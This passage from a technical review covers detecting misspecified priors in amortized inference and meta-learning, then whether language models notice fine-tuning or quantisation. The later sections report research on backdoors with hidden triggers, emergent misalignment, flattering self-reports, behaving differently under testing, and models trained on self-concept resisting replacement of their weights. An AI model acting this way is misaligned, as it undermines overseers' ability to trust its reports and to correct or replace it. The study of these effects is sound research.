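Schmitt and colleagues first tested the detector on a problem with two unknown means and 100 observations per dataset. With two summaries, it detected every error in the prior, whether in its centre or its width. It missed errors in the data model, such as contaminated observations or the wrong amount of noise, but detected those too when given four summaries.

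Two summaries are enough to estimate two means, so the network can discard everything else, including the scatter. Similarly, the average of the motor's readings can't reveal a sensor dropout. But when the data model was wrong, the network with four summaries also made larger errors in its posterior, while the one with two was barely affected. A network that responds to more features of the data can detect more problems, but those problems can also distort its estimates. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend at least two to four times as many summaries as unknowns, which favours detection over robustness.

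In a test on a model of human reaction times, the researchers replaced 10% of the observations with unusually fast responses, unusually slow ones, or both. They measured the network's error as the distance between its posterior and an MCMC posterior for the same data.

| Data | Error of the posterior | Distance of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
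| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast responses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The distance ranked the four cases correctly by error. This is encouraging, but all three gaps were of the same general type.

The number of datasets also matters. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany, then tested it on data from three models that each lacked one component. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught this share of the gaps:

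| Missing component | One time series | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| Reporting of cases | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| A "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

The real German data for March and April 2020 passed the test, and the researchers concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because the data contained only one time series, and with one series the detector would have failed to detect a missing carrier stage 37% of the time.

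Five batches of readings from one robot would not give the same power as five separate time series. The test assumes that each dataset has its own draw from the prior, but all the batches would share one gain. Their summaries would cluster even if the motor were intact, which could cause false alarms. The engineer should either treat the batches as a single dataset or simulate the distances expected by chance with a shared gain.

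### Making the network follow Bayes' rule on real data

A network's answer can be wrong because its prior is outdated or because it calculates the posterior badly. The self-consistency loss that Mishra and colleagues use addresses the calculation. It relies on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

m(y) = p(y | g) × p(g) / p(g | y)

The left side is the prior predictive density of the data, which doesn't depend on g, so the right side must give the same number for every g. If the right side gives different numbers when computed with a network's posterior, that posterior is wrong.

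The table applies this to the motor whose readings average 0.80. One column uses the correct posterior, and the other uses a hypothetical network's posterior, which has the right width but a mean of 0.95.

| Gain put into the formula | Result with the correct posterior (mean 0.889) | Result with the wrong posterior (mean 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.070 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.070 | 0.0008 |

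The loss is the variance of the logarithm of this result over many values of g drawn from the network's posterior. Training reduces it along with the usual error on simulated data. Because the calculation doesn't require the true gain, developers can include real readings from motors whose gain nobody knows.

In the problem with ten unknowns, adding this loss on 32 unlabelled observations gave almost perfect posteriors, even for data far from the training data. Four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement. Mishra and colleagues also modelled air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, using 1,024 simulations and unlabelled real data from eight of the countries. The ordinary network was highly inaccurate for many countries, while the network with the extra loss agreed closely with MCMC for all but one. In a model of a nerve cell with seven unknowns, the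 extra loss reduced the bias of predictions for almost all of 1,000 unfamiliar datasets, although both the unlabelled and the test data were simulated.

The method works best when the likelihood has a known formula, and is less accurate when a second network has to estimate the likelihood. The two networks could even satisfy the method's formula with useless answers, by returning the prior as the posterior and treating any given data as equally likely under every g. Developers therefore also have to keep training both networks on simulated data. The method also needs a network that can compute its posterior density quickly, which excludes some of the most flexible designs.

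Self-consistency does not correct an outdated prior, because it trains the network towards the posterior of the stated model, which for the motor is 0.889, not 0.80. But it can make the network behave like an ordinary Bayesian calculation again, so that tests for conflict and sensitivity have their usual meaning.

### Testing an unfamiliar task by acting on it

Schmitt and colleagues' detector analyzes whatever data it receives. But a meta-learned controller produces its own data by acting, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so it may never take an action that would reveal the change.

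*GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a controller that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. If an engine fails, the controller may attribute the aircraft's behaviour to a strong crosswind, the only explanation its training provides, and send more fuel to the engines. An experienced pilot might instead turn the aircraft from side to side and notice that it responds poorly.

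GalilAI looks for a test of this kind. Suppose a robot has trained on blocks of different weights and now can't lift one:

1. The robot infers a description of the new task from its experience so far. The block seems heavy.
2. It collects the training tasks with the most similar descriptions, in this case the heavy blocks.
3. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits these tasks and the new one into two groups with clearly different outcomes. The score is the smallest distance between the groups minus the largest distance within each group.
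4. If the new task ends up in a group of its own, GalilAI classifies it as outside the training set.

A block that really is heavy will behave like the other heavy blocks whatever the robot does, but if an actuator is broken, some movement should distinguish the new task from all the heavy-block tasks. The four-legged robot also chose movements by how well they would distinguish between explanations, but it compared candidate models of its body, whereas GalilAI compares whole training tasks.

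Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI in simulation, with ten runs per setting. With a three-fingered robot, it raised no false alarms. It always detected a change in how often the robot received sensor data, but it reliably detected changes in the damping of the motors or the mass of the block only when they were large. With simulated walking and running robots, it detected wind well. It was poor at detecting a body mass of 0.8 or 1.2 times the normal value in two of the three robots, and at detecting gravity values close to the normal 9.8. A simpler method, which trained neural networks to predict each environment and compared their predictions, did worse overall.

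The result suggests that GalilAI could miss moderate damage, although a 20% change in mass is not equivalent to a 20% loss of motor strength. Its definition of an unfamiliar task is also narrow, because it requires a change in something that was constant in training. If the training robots had gains between 0.9 and 1.1, a gain of 0.5 would not meet the definition, because the gain had already varied.

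Searching for a good test could be dangerous. The simulated robots learned to drop in free fall to test gravity, to do headstands to test their mass and to do front flips in the wind. A real robot with a suspected fault would need limits on what it may try. It would also need a simulator or stored copies of its training tasks to compare outcomes.

### Unfamiliar data can be harmless, and familiar data harmful

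An objection to both detectors is that they measure how far new data or a new task is from training, when what matters is whether the system gets the answer wrong. A network can perform well on unfamiliar data and badly on data that resembles its training data.

Schmitt and colleagues' own results support the objection. They trained networks to infer the handwriting style of simulated images of the digits 0 to 4, using a prior for style that was half as wide as it should have been. They then tested the networks on more extreme styles and on new digits. These are some of the results for a network that also received the digit's label:

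| Test images | Distance from training | Error in the inferred style |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits, familiar styles | 0.026 | 0.124 |
| Familiar digits, extreme styles | 0.165 | 0.896 |
| The new digit 9 | 2.470 | 0.693 |

The digit 9 was about 15 times as far from the training data as the extreme styles, where the fault came from a wrong prior, but the network made smaller errors on the 9. Both were farther from the training data than the familiar images, so the detector could still warn that something was wrong, but the distance was a poor guide to the size of the error.

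Forcing real data to resemble simulated data can make the estimates worse. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, tested methods that train the summary network to give real and simulated data similar summaries. This helped when the real data contained noise that the simulator lacked, because the network learned to filter out the noise. It could fail when the prior was wrong, because the network then also discarded the evidence against the prior. If the alignment is strong enough, the posterior moves back towards the prior. For the weakened motor, the network would treat the low readings as noise and estimate a gain close to 1.0. The distance between real and simulated summaries would then be small even though the prior was wrong.

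*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) uses distance only as a first filter, because a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean a better posterior. By default, a dataset goes to a second check if its distance is greater than that of 95% of the training datasets. The second check draws values from the network's posterior and calculates the same ratio as the self-consistency loss for each one. If a few draws have far larger ratios than the rest, the network's posterior is a poor match for the correct one. Pareto k̂ measures how much these large ratios dominate. If it is 0.7 or lower, the ratios can be used as weights to correct the network's answer; otherwise, the workflow switches to MCMC.

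This is a good way to save computation, but it leaves two gaps. Datasets that look familiar skip the second check, so that check won't catch errors on them unless the user runs it on every dataset. And like self-consistency, the check tests whether the network calculated the posterior correctly, not whether the prior still describes the machine.

### Measuring negative transfer

The most direct answer to the objection is to measure whether the old prior makes results worse. Negative transfer means that a system does worse on a new task with what it learned from earlier tasks than it would have done without it. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, define it as:

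negative transfer = expected loss with transfer − expected loss of a model trained only on the new task

A positive value means that the transfer did harm.

The motor example shows that a prior can be wrong without making the estimate worse. With five readings, the average alone has a typical error (root mean square) of 0.045. Using the old prior raises this error to 0.092 if the true gain is 0.80, but lowers it to 0.025 if the true gain is 1.0. The two methods are equally accurate when the gain is about 0.084 away from 1.0. A robot whose motor had weakened to 0.95 would therefore estimate the gain better with its slightly outdated prior than without it. These figures measure only the accuracy of the estimate, and a decision to lift a heavy load could still be unsafe.

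Mäkinen and colleagues study meta-learners that use one prior for every task. They replace it with a prior whose centre depends on the task:

centre of the prior = θ + W × z

Here θ is the shared centre, z is a list of numbers that describes the causal mechanism behind the task, and W is a learned matrix that converts this description into a shift in the parameters. Tasks with similar mechanisms get similar priors. For a new task, an expert helps locate z by answering questions about which of two earlier tasks the new one resembles more.

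They also derive a limit on how much the choice of prior can matter. The difference in expected loss between the prior for the new task and one centred on the average training task is at most:

(M × ‖W‖ / 2σ) × (expert error + error in the causal descriptions + distance of the new task from the average)

M is the largest possible loss, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the prior. The limit grows in proportion to the distance and is higher for a narrower prior. It is only an upper limit, so there may be no harm even on a distant task.

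In a simulated test with 30 runs, the shared prior caused more negative transfer the further the new tasks were from the training tasks. The causal prior outperformed training without transfer at every distance. A prior based on correlations instead of causes did best when the new task was close to the training tasks, but lost this advantage as the distance grew. The causal prior used the true z in this test, which a real system wouldn't have.

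They then tried to predict diseases from the health records of the UK Biobank, a large British study. Standard meta-learning generally helped a little, but not for heart attacks. The table shows the probability that each method predicts a higher risk for a random patient with the disease than for one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Score for heart attacks |
|---|---|
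| No transfer | 0.704 |
| Three standard meta-learners | 0.695 to 0.701 |
| Task-dependent prior, simulated expert | 0.677 to 0.693 |
| Task-dependent prior, descriptions from a larger dataset | 0.705 to 0.714 |

The standard meta-learners' small deficit could be chance, since scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. The lowest score, 0.677, is less likely to be chance, and it came from one version of the researchers' own method. A task-dependent prior can do harm if it puts the new task in the wrong place. The "expert" was a program that already had estimates of the diseases' causal similarity, so the experiment doesn't show how well real doctors would do.

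Chronic obstructive lung disease (J44) and asthma (J45) were the two diseases furthest from the training tasks by the researchers' best-performing measure of causal similarity. Transfer helped with both, so distance again failed to predict harm. To measure harm directly, the researchers had to train a separate model on each new disease and compare the results on patients whose outcomes they knew. A damaged robot would similarly need enough data from its changed body to train a second controller, and more data to compare the two controllers.

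## Whether language models notice that they have been changed

A language model can answer questions about itself, so after fine-tuning or quantising one, an operator could ask it whether its behaviour has changed. This would take much less work than testing the behaviour again, but it works only if the model's self-reports (what it says about its own state or behaviour when asked) change along with the behaviour. They sometimes do after fine-tuning, but there is very little sign that they do after quantisation.

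### Self-reports that follow fine-tuning

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to prefer gambles. They trained it on multiple-choice questions, such as a choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100, where the target answer was always the riskier option. They kept words such as "risk" out of the data. They trained a cautious version on the same questions with the answers swapped, then asked each model for one word to describe its risk-related behaviour.

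| Model | Answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on risky choices | bold 54%, aggressive 23%, reckless 20%, others 3% |
| Trained on cautious choices | cautious 100% |
| GPT-4o without this training | balanced 34%, cautious 29%, calculated 11%, others 26% |

The risk-trained model also reported more appetite for risk on seven other questions. One was a request to explain photosynthesis, with the instruction that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. In a harder test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to get users to say a particular word, and the model could later report this goal even though the word never appeared in its training data.

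The models were less informative about backdoors, which are behaviours that occur only after a particular trigger. They could sometimes recognise that they had a backdoor but couldn't give an example of its trigger, the information an operator would most need.

Another result makes it less clear that these reports are about the model itself. The risk-trained model also tended to describe other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as risk-seeking, though less strongly. The training may have made the model more likely to call anyone risk-seeking. When the researchers added examples of six other people making ordinary choices, this effect almost disappeared, even for people who weren't in the examples, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. Developers who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes would seldom include such examples.

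Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models could predict features of their own single replies without writing out any reasoning. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, then give it the prompt in a separate conversation and check. At first, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time on new kinds of task, up from 32.6%. Llama 70B, trained on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time. Llama 70B also predicted itself better than GPT-4o could predict it (48.5% against 31.8%). Each model therefore seems to have had some information about itself that wasn't in the examples.

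The researchers then changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples involved the model predicting its own behaviour. The table covers new prompts on which its behaviour had changed.

| Property of the reply | Prediction matches new behaviour | Matches old behaviour | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
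| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% | 56.8% |
| Whether it takes a given ethical stance | 76.0% | 24.0% | none |
| Whether it picks one of two given options | 66.4% | 33.6% | none |
| Average over all properties | 35.4% | 21.7% | 42.9% |

Predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old, but on average they were right only about a third of the time. The two properties with the best results each have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

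Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a property of its reply by working out the reply internally and then identifying that property. If so, the prediction comes from the same changed weights as the reply, and there is no stored self-description to go out of date. This would also explain why the method fails on longer outputs. The models struggled to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training did not consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

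Models fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as answering trivia questions wrongly or writing insecure code, can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a 2026 experiment, researchers caused this in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to undo it. None of the training data asked the models to assess themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first training, then fell to 0.19 after the second. Measured harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia answers and to 0.39 after training on insecure code. Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

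Fine-tuning may have given these models a harmful character that also describes itself as harmful, as a villain in a story might, without giving them any access to their own behaviour. That might not matter to an operator who only wants a warning, as long as the description and the behaviour change together, but they did not always. After the corrective training, the two smaller models often remained more harmful than they were originally, even though their self-ratings had already dropped. An operator who relied on the ratings would have put these models back into use too soon.

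### Self-reports that describe AI in general

A model's self-report can be accurate even if it contains no information specific to that model. If nearly all AI assistants find law harder than geography, a model can predict its own weak subjects by describing a typical assistant. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared models' answers about themselves with their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

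The study used nine behavioural tests and 12 models from six labs, counting three models twice because it ran them both with and without reasoning. It divided each test into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition was a school or university subject, and the study measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so it shows how well the model predicted which subjects it was most likely to give in on.

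| Information given | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When the model was given only a description, its self-reports were almost useless for predicting its behaviour. Showing it the exact questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own.

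These results would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because there would then be nothing individual to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is its own as:

individual share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 in tests of which subjects a model finds difficult, but about 0.97 in tests of whether an agent follows its operator's policies. On the policy tests, even predictions based on the exact questions had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. The models saw only the opening of a long interaction in those tests, which may partly explain the low correlations.

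A model's self-reports may still contain some information specific to that model. After the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour could predict, predictions based on exact questions still correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). For self-reports based on a description, the correlation was 0.04, which is consistent with zero.

Asking a model about itself also made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The larger models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better at self-report than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

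Giving a model its own test record raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but a separate model that read the same record reached 0.28. The useful information was in the record, so an operator who has the record doesn't need the model's own interpretation.

### The fixed-point problem

If a model lacks self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it by measuring how the model behaves and fine-tuning the model to report the results. But the same weights produce both the reports and the behaviour, so this training can change the behaviour the model is learning to describe.

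Suppose a model agrees with users 60% of the time. Developers train it to report 60%, but the training raises the actual rate to 70%, so the report is 10 points too low. They return to the original model and train it to report 70%. If the actual rate is then 71%, the report is only 1 point too low. The report and the behaviour agree only at a fixed point, where training the model to report a certain rate produces a model with exactly that rate. Repeated rounds approach such a point if a change in the reported rate causes a smaller change in the actual rate.

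Blandfort and Pawar tried one round of this with four models. The behaviour was each model's tendency to say "yes" whatever the question. They measured it as the gap between how often the model endorsed something when "yes" was the endorsing answer and how often it did so when "no" was. The models predicted this gap for 40 categories of question they had not seen in training.

| Model | Change in the gap, in percentage points | Correlation of predictions with own behaviour, before training | With old behaviour, after training | With own new behaviour, after training |
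|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

All four models learned to predict themselves better, and the training changed all four, Llama most of all.

The correlations support the fixed-point problem less clearly than the paper suggests. The column labels are brief, but on the most natural reading, only Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour clearly better than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better, although the paper singles it out as a model that partly describes its former self. A high correlation with the new behaviour doesn't rule out the problem, because correlation doesn't change when every category shifts by the same amount. If all of Llama's gaps had risen by 27 points, predictions that matched the old gaps exactly would still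 correlate perfectly with the new ones but be 27 points too low.

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides stronger evidence that training on self-descriptions can change behaviour. Hao and Ho trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its current running process or its goal, and filtered out any that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. Even so, models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. In 72 of 75 comparisons across the self-descriptions, models and measures, training made the model more protective of what it identified with. A developer who trains a model to describe itself may therefore also give it new preferences.

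The knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar added through training was also narrow. In a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. About 0.12 of this rise probably came from Gemma behaving more like other models, which makes generic answers more accurate. The gain did not carry over to the tests of sycophancy or ability.

### How far the findings conflict

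The studies measured different things. Betley and colleagues gave models one strong, consistent tendency and asked whether they had it. Binder and colleagues asked about a detail of one reply. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a behaviour occurs and how that rate varies between situations.

A model can do well on the first kind of question and badly on the third. Suppose a model gives in to users 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three subjects, and fine-tuning raises these rates to 50%, 60% and 70%. If the model reports 20% for every subject before the change and 60% for every subject afterwards, it has tracked the average change exactly. But it would score zero on Blandfort and Pawar's main measure both times, because its answers don't vary between subjects. Their low correlations therefore don't contradict the finding that models can report a broad new trait. They also compared models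 before and after a change only in their fine-tuning experiments.

Blandfort and Pawar tested the difference between the second and third kinds by repeating Binder and colleagues' training on four models. Llama's accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its rates across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved substantially on single replies but little or not at all on rates.

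A tentative explanation is that a model processing a prompt already computes what it would reply, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. A rate across hundreds of situations results from the whole set of weights, and the model may not represent it anywhere while processing one question. In that case, it could only memorise the rate, which can go out of date. One suggested test is to look for the rates in the model's internal activity, but nobody has yet done this in these experiments.

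Researchers still disagree about where accurate reports come from. Binder and colleagues interpret their results as privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Blandfort and Pawar find almost no such advantage for rates. For the broad traits, a useful check based on the friend called Lucy would be to ask the fine-tuned model about AI agents in general as well as about itself. If both answers moved by the same amount, the report would be evidence of a change in the model, but not of self-knowledge.

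All these changes are also easier to report than most. Betley and colleagues trained the model to choose the risky option every time, which ordinary words such as "bold" describe well. An unintended side effect of training might be a 5-point rise in errors on one kind of task, which no common word describes. None of these experiments shows that a model would report such a change.

### What happens after quantisation

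Fine-tuning teaches a model new behaviour, and the same examples may also teach it words for that behaviour, whereas quantisation only rounds the weights. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether models can detect quantisation. It compared the original 16-bit versions of four models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, with 8-bit and 4-bit versions made using the quantisation methods GPTQ, AWQ and round-to-nearest.

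The researchers first asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantised and how many bits its weights had, using 240 wordings of each question. The answers of the 8-bit versions did not differ meaningfully from those of the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantised, but the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Answers also varied considerably between quantisation methods. Showing a model a sample of its own output before asking did not consistently help.

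The amount of change to detect varied widely. Qwen3-32B scored 69.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and lost 43.3 points after 4-bit round-to-nearest quantisation. With 8-bit GPTQ, all four models stayed within 0.2 points of their original scores, so an operator would have little reason to care whether the models detected the change.

The researchers then tested whether the information was missing or the models just weren't using it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity, to identify whether a model was the 16-, 8- or 4-bit version. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. One probe used the 16-bit model's activity as it processed text that each version had produced. Another used the activity of the versions themselves while they read identical prompts. The researchers also trained the models to make these judgements.

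| Method | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on generated text | 33% | just under 40% |
| Probe on internal activity | 33% | nearly 100% in many layers |
| Model trained to judge one text | 33% | 35 to 39% |
| Model trained to pick the requested version from two texts | 50% | 58 to 64% |
| Model trained to pick the requested version from three texts | 33% | 61 to 63% |
| Model trained to report its own bits, same quantisation method | 33% | 100% |

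The probe on internal activity performed at chance before the first quantised layer and almost perfectly immediately after it. Quantisation therefore leaves a clear trace inside the model, although its effect on individual texts is faint. The trained models could recognise severe damage when they compared texts side by side. Given texts from all three versions, they identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but the 16-bit and 8-bit ones less than half the time.

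For the last row, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights to work with all three versions of a model. The question and the preceding conversation were identical for all three, so the versions could be told apart only by their internal activity. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with three identical copies of a 16-bit model, and accuracy never rose above chance.

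This apparent self-monitoring didn't generalise, because training had taught the models to label particular traces rather than to recognise quantisation in general. On 8-bit versions made with AWQ or round-to-nearest, which were not in the training data, the models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers kept GPTQ and only changed its group size, the number of weights that share a rounding scale. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked more generally whether the models were quantised or had an anomaly, the trained models said yes more often, even at 16 bits.

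Some internal changes are easier for a model to report. For *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers added a pattern representing a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activity, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. With a moderate injection, Gemma3-27B reported one in 10.8% of cases, and it never did so without an injection. The researchers suspected that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8%, and false alarms rose to 7.3%. Models may therefore be able to report more than they normally do.

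An injected concept may be easier to detect than quantisation because it doesn't fit the rest of the conversation. Quantisation affects every step of the computation in every conversation, so the model never has an undamaged state to compare with. Izawa and colleagues propose training models to remember a reference pattern of their original activity and report departures from it. This might work for unfamiliar quantisation methods, but they have not tested it.

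### The comparison with anosognosia

Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which people do not recognise their own impairments caused by brain damage. A patient who is paralysed on one side may insist that both arms work normally. Izawa and colleagues use the condition as an analogy for a quantised model whose abilities have declined while its self-assessment has stayed the same.

Some patients who are unaware of a deficit can recognise it from an outside perspective, and earlier clinical studies found that watching a video of themselves can restore their awareness. The experiments on language models showed a model its own text for the same reason. This probably failed partly because the text contained so little evidence of the change. A video of a paralysed arm shows an obvious problem, whereas even a trained probe could barely distinguish the outputs of a 4-bit model from those of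 the original.

The causes also differ. In people, the condition results from damage to parts of the brain that monitored the body. The researchers think language models probably never developed such monitoring. A remedy may therefore have no earlier ability to restore.

The experiments had limits that could make the models look less capable than they are. The models answered without reasoning first, and none had more than 32 billion parameters. Each question was about the number of bits or whether the model had been modified internally, and a model might fail to identify either even if it could tell that its answers had become worse.

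### Decisions based on an inflated self-assessment

For many purposes, a model only needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to succeed, even if it can't tell that someone has quantised it. Barkan and colleagues tested how errors in this estimate affect decisions by offering models a series of nine coding contracts. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect self-knowledge would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

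If p is the true probability of success, the expected profit from accepting is:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = 2p − 1 dollars

A model should therefore accept when p is above 0.5. If it overestimates p, it can apply this rule correctly and still accept contracts that lose money. For example, the 4-bit model in Khan and colleagues' simulation had an average confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.35. If it used that confidence as its estimate of p, it would expect to earn $0.36 per contract but would lose $0.30. Before quantisation, when its accuracy was 0.49, it would have lost $0.02 per contract.

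A model could in principle correct its estimate of its own abilities from experience. Each model in the contract experiment could see its earlier attempts and their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which raised its profits. Its stated estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it improved mainly by becoming more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still earned about nothing. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, though it could complete only about half of the tasks in its history.

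Working through a long task did not reliably make models better at judging their own performance either. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 software problems and asked them to update their estimated chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned before answering were no better calibrated than the others. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and none had been damaged. Since even undamaged models can be poor at noticing failure, an operator shouldn't count on a quantised agent to recognise from its own mistakes that it has become less capable.

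### Which checks an operator can rely on

Measuring the behaviour again is the most dependable check, because it doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. The operator should choose tasks that resemble the model's actual work and include the safety behaviour that matters in that work. During deployment, statistical alarms on measured failures can continue the check. However, any test covers only the situations in it. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a possibility Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge they could not rule out.

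The measurements are more informative if the operator keeps the earlier version and runs both on the same questions. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80% to 77%. If the two versions had answered different questions, the drop would be only 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. If they answered the same questions, the operator can count the answers that changed. If 50 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the difference is 30 / √70, or 3.6 standard errors. The operator can also check whether the new errors have something in common. Comparison also helped in the quantisation results, where the trained models could identify 4-bit text far better with other versions beside it.

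Internal probes were extremely accurate in the quantisation experiment, but their uses are limited. Training one requires access to the model's internal activity and labelled examples of each version, and an operator who has those already knows which version is which. A probe trained on one kind of quantisation may also fail on another, as the trained self-reports did. Comparing checksums is an easier way to find out whether a weight file has changed. Probes also don't measure damage. They distinguished the 8-bit GPTQ versions from the originals almost perfectly, although their test scores were nearly the same.

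Self-reports are most useful as an easy source of warnings after fine-tuning. If the earlier version called itself cautious and the new one calls itself reckless, the operator has good reason to run more tests on risky decisions. It makes sense to ask in several formats and to ask about AI agents in general, since the generic question produces less flattering answers. Operators should give almost no weight to an unchanged or reassuring report, because the smaller GPT-4.1 models' self-ratings improved before their behaviour had fully recovered, and none of these experiments gave a model an incentive to hide how it had changed.

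## Deciding whether to keep, widen, replace or relearn the prior

After an alarm, once the operator has ruled out a faulty sensor, a system can keep its old prior, widen it so that new data count for more, replace it with one that engineers prepared in advance, or relearn it. The choice depends largely on how much new data each option needs, because a damaged machine may be unable to collect much safely.

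### Keeping a prior that is wrong but useful

A prior can be wrong about how well each action will work and still be a good list of actions to try. Cully, Clune and colleagues showed this with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). They first simulated the intact robot and searched for a fast gait for each of many ways of walking, described by the share of time each leg touches the ground. This gave them a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

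After damage, the robot uses the map as the prior of a Gaussian process. Its predicted speed for a gait x is:

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (F − P_tested)

P(x) is the map's prediction, F lists the speeds measured so far, and P_tested lists the map's predictions for those gaits. As in SafeOpt, k and K measure how similar the gaits are, with the noise included in K. The robot therefore learns a correction to the map instead of a new map. If a gait with a predicted speed of 0.30 m/s reaches only 0.10 m/s, its prediction drops by almost 0.20 m/s, and the predictions for similar gaits drop by less. The robot starts with low confidence in the map, so a few tests can outweigh it.

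The robot then tries another gait whose predicted speed is high or uncertain. It stops when it has measured a speed above 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

| Damage | Hand-designed gait | Gait after adaptation (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
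| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

After damage, adaptation typically took 66 seconds and eight trials, though 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. Without the map, the same kind of search over the gait's 36 original settings found none that worked.

Most of the map was wrong for the robot with a missing leg. As the robot tested gaits, large areas of high predicted speed disappeared from the map, and most of the good gaits that remained hardly used that leg. The old prior helped because it contained many different ways of walking. The meta-trained agents that kept searching for a goal on the wrong side of a circle lacked that variety.

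It also helped that a bad guess only made the robot walk slowly for a few seconds. Each mistake would have worse consequences for a robot that tests its strength by lifting heavy loads.

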